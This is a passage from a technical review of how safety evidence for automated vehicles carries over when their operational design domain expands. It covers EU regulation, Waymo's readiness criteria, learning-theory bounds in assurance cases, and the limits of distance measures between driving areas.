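*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the regulation's criteria for acceptable risk use human driving as a baseline and are specific to the system's ODD. A larger ODD therefore seems to need its own criteria, and a good record in the old ODD would not show that the vehicle meets them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve a larger ODD, as it did for Waymo.

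A search of public material on UL 4600, the UN rules and the EU regulation found no sign that any of them accepts a numerical similarity measure as evidence that a failure rate carries over. A developer could still include one in a safety case, but the assessor would have no agreed way to weigh it.

### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company applies the same analysis before it expands into new areas. The criteria include predicted collision rates compared with a human benchmark, simulated conflicts that other road users start, compliance with traffic rules, scenarios with a high potential for injury, and cybersecurity, but none of the twelve measures similarity between areas.

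Waymo compares areas as part of its testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes an assessment of how a new ODD differs from earlier ones and which test scenarios engineers have carried over or created. The comparison helps reviewers interpret the test results but does not replace them. Waymo still runs the candidate software on the scenarios for the new ODD and checks the results against its acceptance criteria.

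Waymo's reviewers also combine tests of the new release with data from earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues leave out numerical targets and do not give a numerical test of relevance, and they think the total risk from all sources cannot yet be fully quantified. Waymo therefore combines the twelve results partly by judgement. This is less precise than a bound, but it uses evidence about how the vehicle behaves, which no measure of distance between areas includes.

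Favarò and colleagues also treat the size of a launch as a way to control risk. Waymo can cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities, for example because rainfall patterns may differ between cities even within the permitted range. A loose bound could help set such a cap. In the four-scenario example, the ratio bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ implies at most 0.29 failures on average in the first 1,000 scenarios, while the TV bound would allow 100. The smaller figure is useful for planning, provided conditional failure rates stay the same. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do.

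### Learning theory in earlier assurance arguments

A search of the published literature found no safety case that uses a divergence bound. The nearest attempts use other parts of learning theory or quantify how often a system operates outside its intended scope.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, come closest to a complete numerical argument. Their example is a program that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. If q is an upper limit on its failure rate from tests within this scope, and o is the probability that someone uses it outside the scope, then

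failure probability ≤ q · (1 − o) + o

The formula assumes that the program always fails outside its scope. If the target failure rate is 0.002 and the share of use outside the scope, o, is 0.0005, the tests have to show a failure rate of at most about 0.0015. Errors in the test labels also lower this limit. With perfect labels and no use outside the scope, the program must miss fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 test images. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

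Kläs and colleagues concede that statistics alone usually can't provide o, so they rely partly on expert estimates. They recommend advanced detectors that warn when an input is out of scope, but question whether the calculation should count them, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They make an exception for simple checks such as GPS position. The formula is sound for a car that occasionally strays across a border, but it can't support an expansion. A car that moves permanently from Germany to France is always out of scope, so o equals 1 and the bound is vacuous.

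*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using bounds from learning theory directly in hazard analysis. Engineers would bound a classifier's error rate, calculate how much that error contributes to a hazard, and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate. If the bound were too high, they would collect more data and train again. Kaindl and Kramer call this a vision paper and acknowledge that the best bounds they discuss differ from measured errors by orders of magnitude. The usual theory also requires the training and test data to have the same distribution, and even adding difficult cases to the training data can break that condition. They leave changing distributions to future work, and give a Californian highway and an old Italian city as an example of two settings that may need different models.

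*Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region* (2021) uses the theory for a narrower purpose. It trains a program on an idealised model of a physical system to predict which states of the real system are safe. It extends a theorem based on the HΔH-divergence to justify generating training states that resemble the real ones. Better training data can reduce the distance between the two sets of states, but the paper acknowledges that the difference in correct labels "cannot be changed", because it depends on how the model differs from the real system.

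*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments about the probability that a classifier errs on a random input. The method combines an operational profile with evidence of how well the classifier withstands small changes to its inputs. It estimates the failure probability for a stated distribution and does not bound that probability using the distribution's distance from another. A developer entering a new city would need a new profile and a new assessment.

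Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have the most direct plan for using a distance in a safety argument. They intend to link their measure of how well a scenario suite represents a TOD to their Bayesian method, so that comparing two TODs would support the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse. Because TV is the same in both directions, the comparison would also have to account for how often the vehicle fails in each kind of scenario.

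Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* uses recorded dependencies instead of a bound. The method links each safety requirement and hazard analysis to the parts of the environment it depends on. When a developer changes the ODD, an algorithm finds the requirements and analyses that need attention. For a move from Japan to Europe, this could identify which parts of the safety case to redo. It would miss any dependency that engineers had not recorded, and it does not estimate a failure rate.

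### Uses that require less of the theory

A measured difference can justify rejecting a similarity claim, whatever the values of λ and the vehicle's failure rate. The test becomes misleading if assessors treat any detectable difference as a reason to refuse a launch. For the two weeks in the DiDi recordings, about 900 test scenarios are enough to show that the classifier does better than guessing, so that rule would forbid the vehicle from driving next week in the city where it already operates. The classifier may also be detecting a new camera or a different safety driver. An assessor should set the permitted distance in advance and find out what the classifier has detected.

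Ranking candidate areas by distance takes little effort and may help a developer decide where to collect data first, but it can put them in the wrong order of safety. Suppose two cities are candidates for expansion from the source area in the four-scenario example. In the first, an extra 2 percent of scenarios are flooded roads instead of plain following, so TV is 0.02. In the second, an extra 20 percent are left turns instead of plain following, so TV is 0.20. If conditional failure rates stay the same, the vehicle fails about 203 times per million scenarios in the first city and 2.9 times in the second, so the failure rate is about 70 times higher in the city that ranks as closer. A ranking that multiplies each scenario's share in the candidate city by the vehicle's known failure rate in that scenario, then sums the results, would put the two cities in the right order, although it would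 still not account for local customs.

Density ratios are more useful for planning tests. A high ratio means that a scenario is rarer in the source record than in the area where the vehicle will drive, and the reliability methods described earlier can be used to estimate how much extra testing it needs. A high ratio does not mean that the scenario is dangerous, so a developer who looked only at ratios might spend the test budget on unusual but harmless street furniture. The test plan must also account for severity, as Waymo's criterion for scenarios with a high potential for injury does. Familiar scenarios that require new behaviour, such as left turns in a city with a different custom, do not have high ratios. Some of the test budget should therefore go to scenarios that are equally common in both areas.

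The three claims are also a good checklist for informal arguments. If a developer says that two cities are similar because their roads and weather match, an assessor can see that this is partial evidence for the second claim and none for the third. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) illustrates the same benefit with an argument that a program draws large enough boxes around pedestrians. When the argument is written in logic, its premises must include that the training data faithfully approximate the ODD and that the human-drawn labels contain the pedestrians. Without the premise about labels, the conclusion would be uncertain even if all the other premises were certain.

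A completed checklist can look like a calculation even when its most important entry, the change in conditional failure rates, is a guess. A developer might enter "negligible", but a safety case needs a number, a reason for it and an assessor's probability that it is wrong. The checklist also covers only how often the vehicle fails. If the new city has faster roads, the same failure rate can lead to much worse injuries, because a car has four times as much kinetic energy at 60 mph as at 30 mph.
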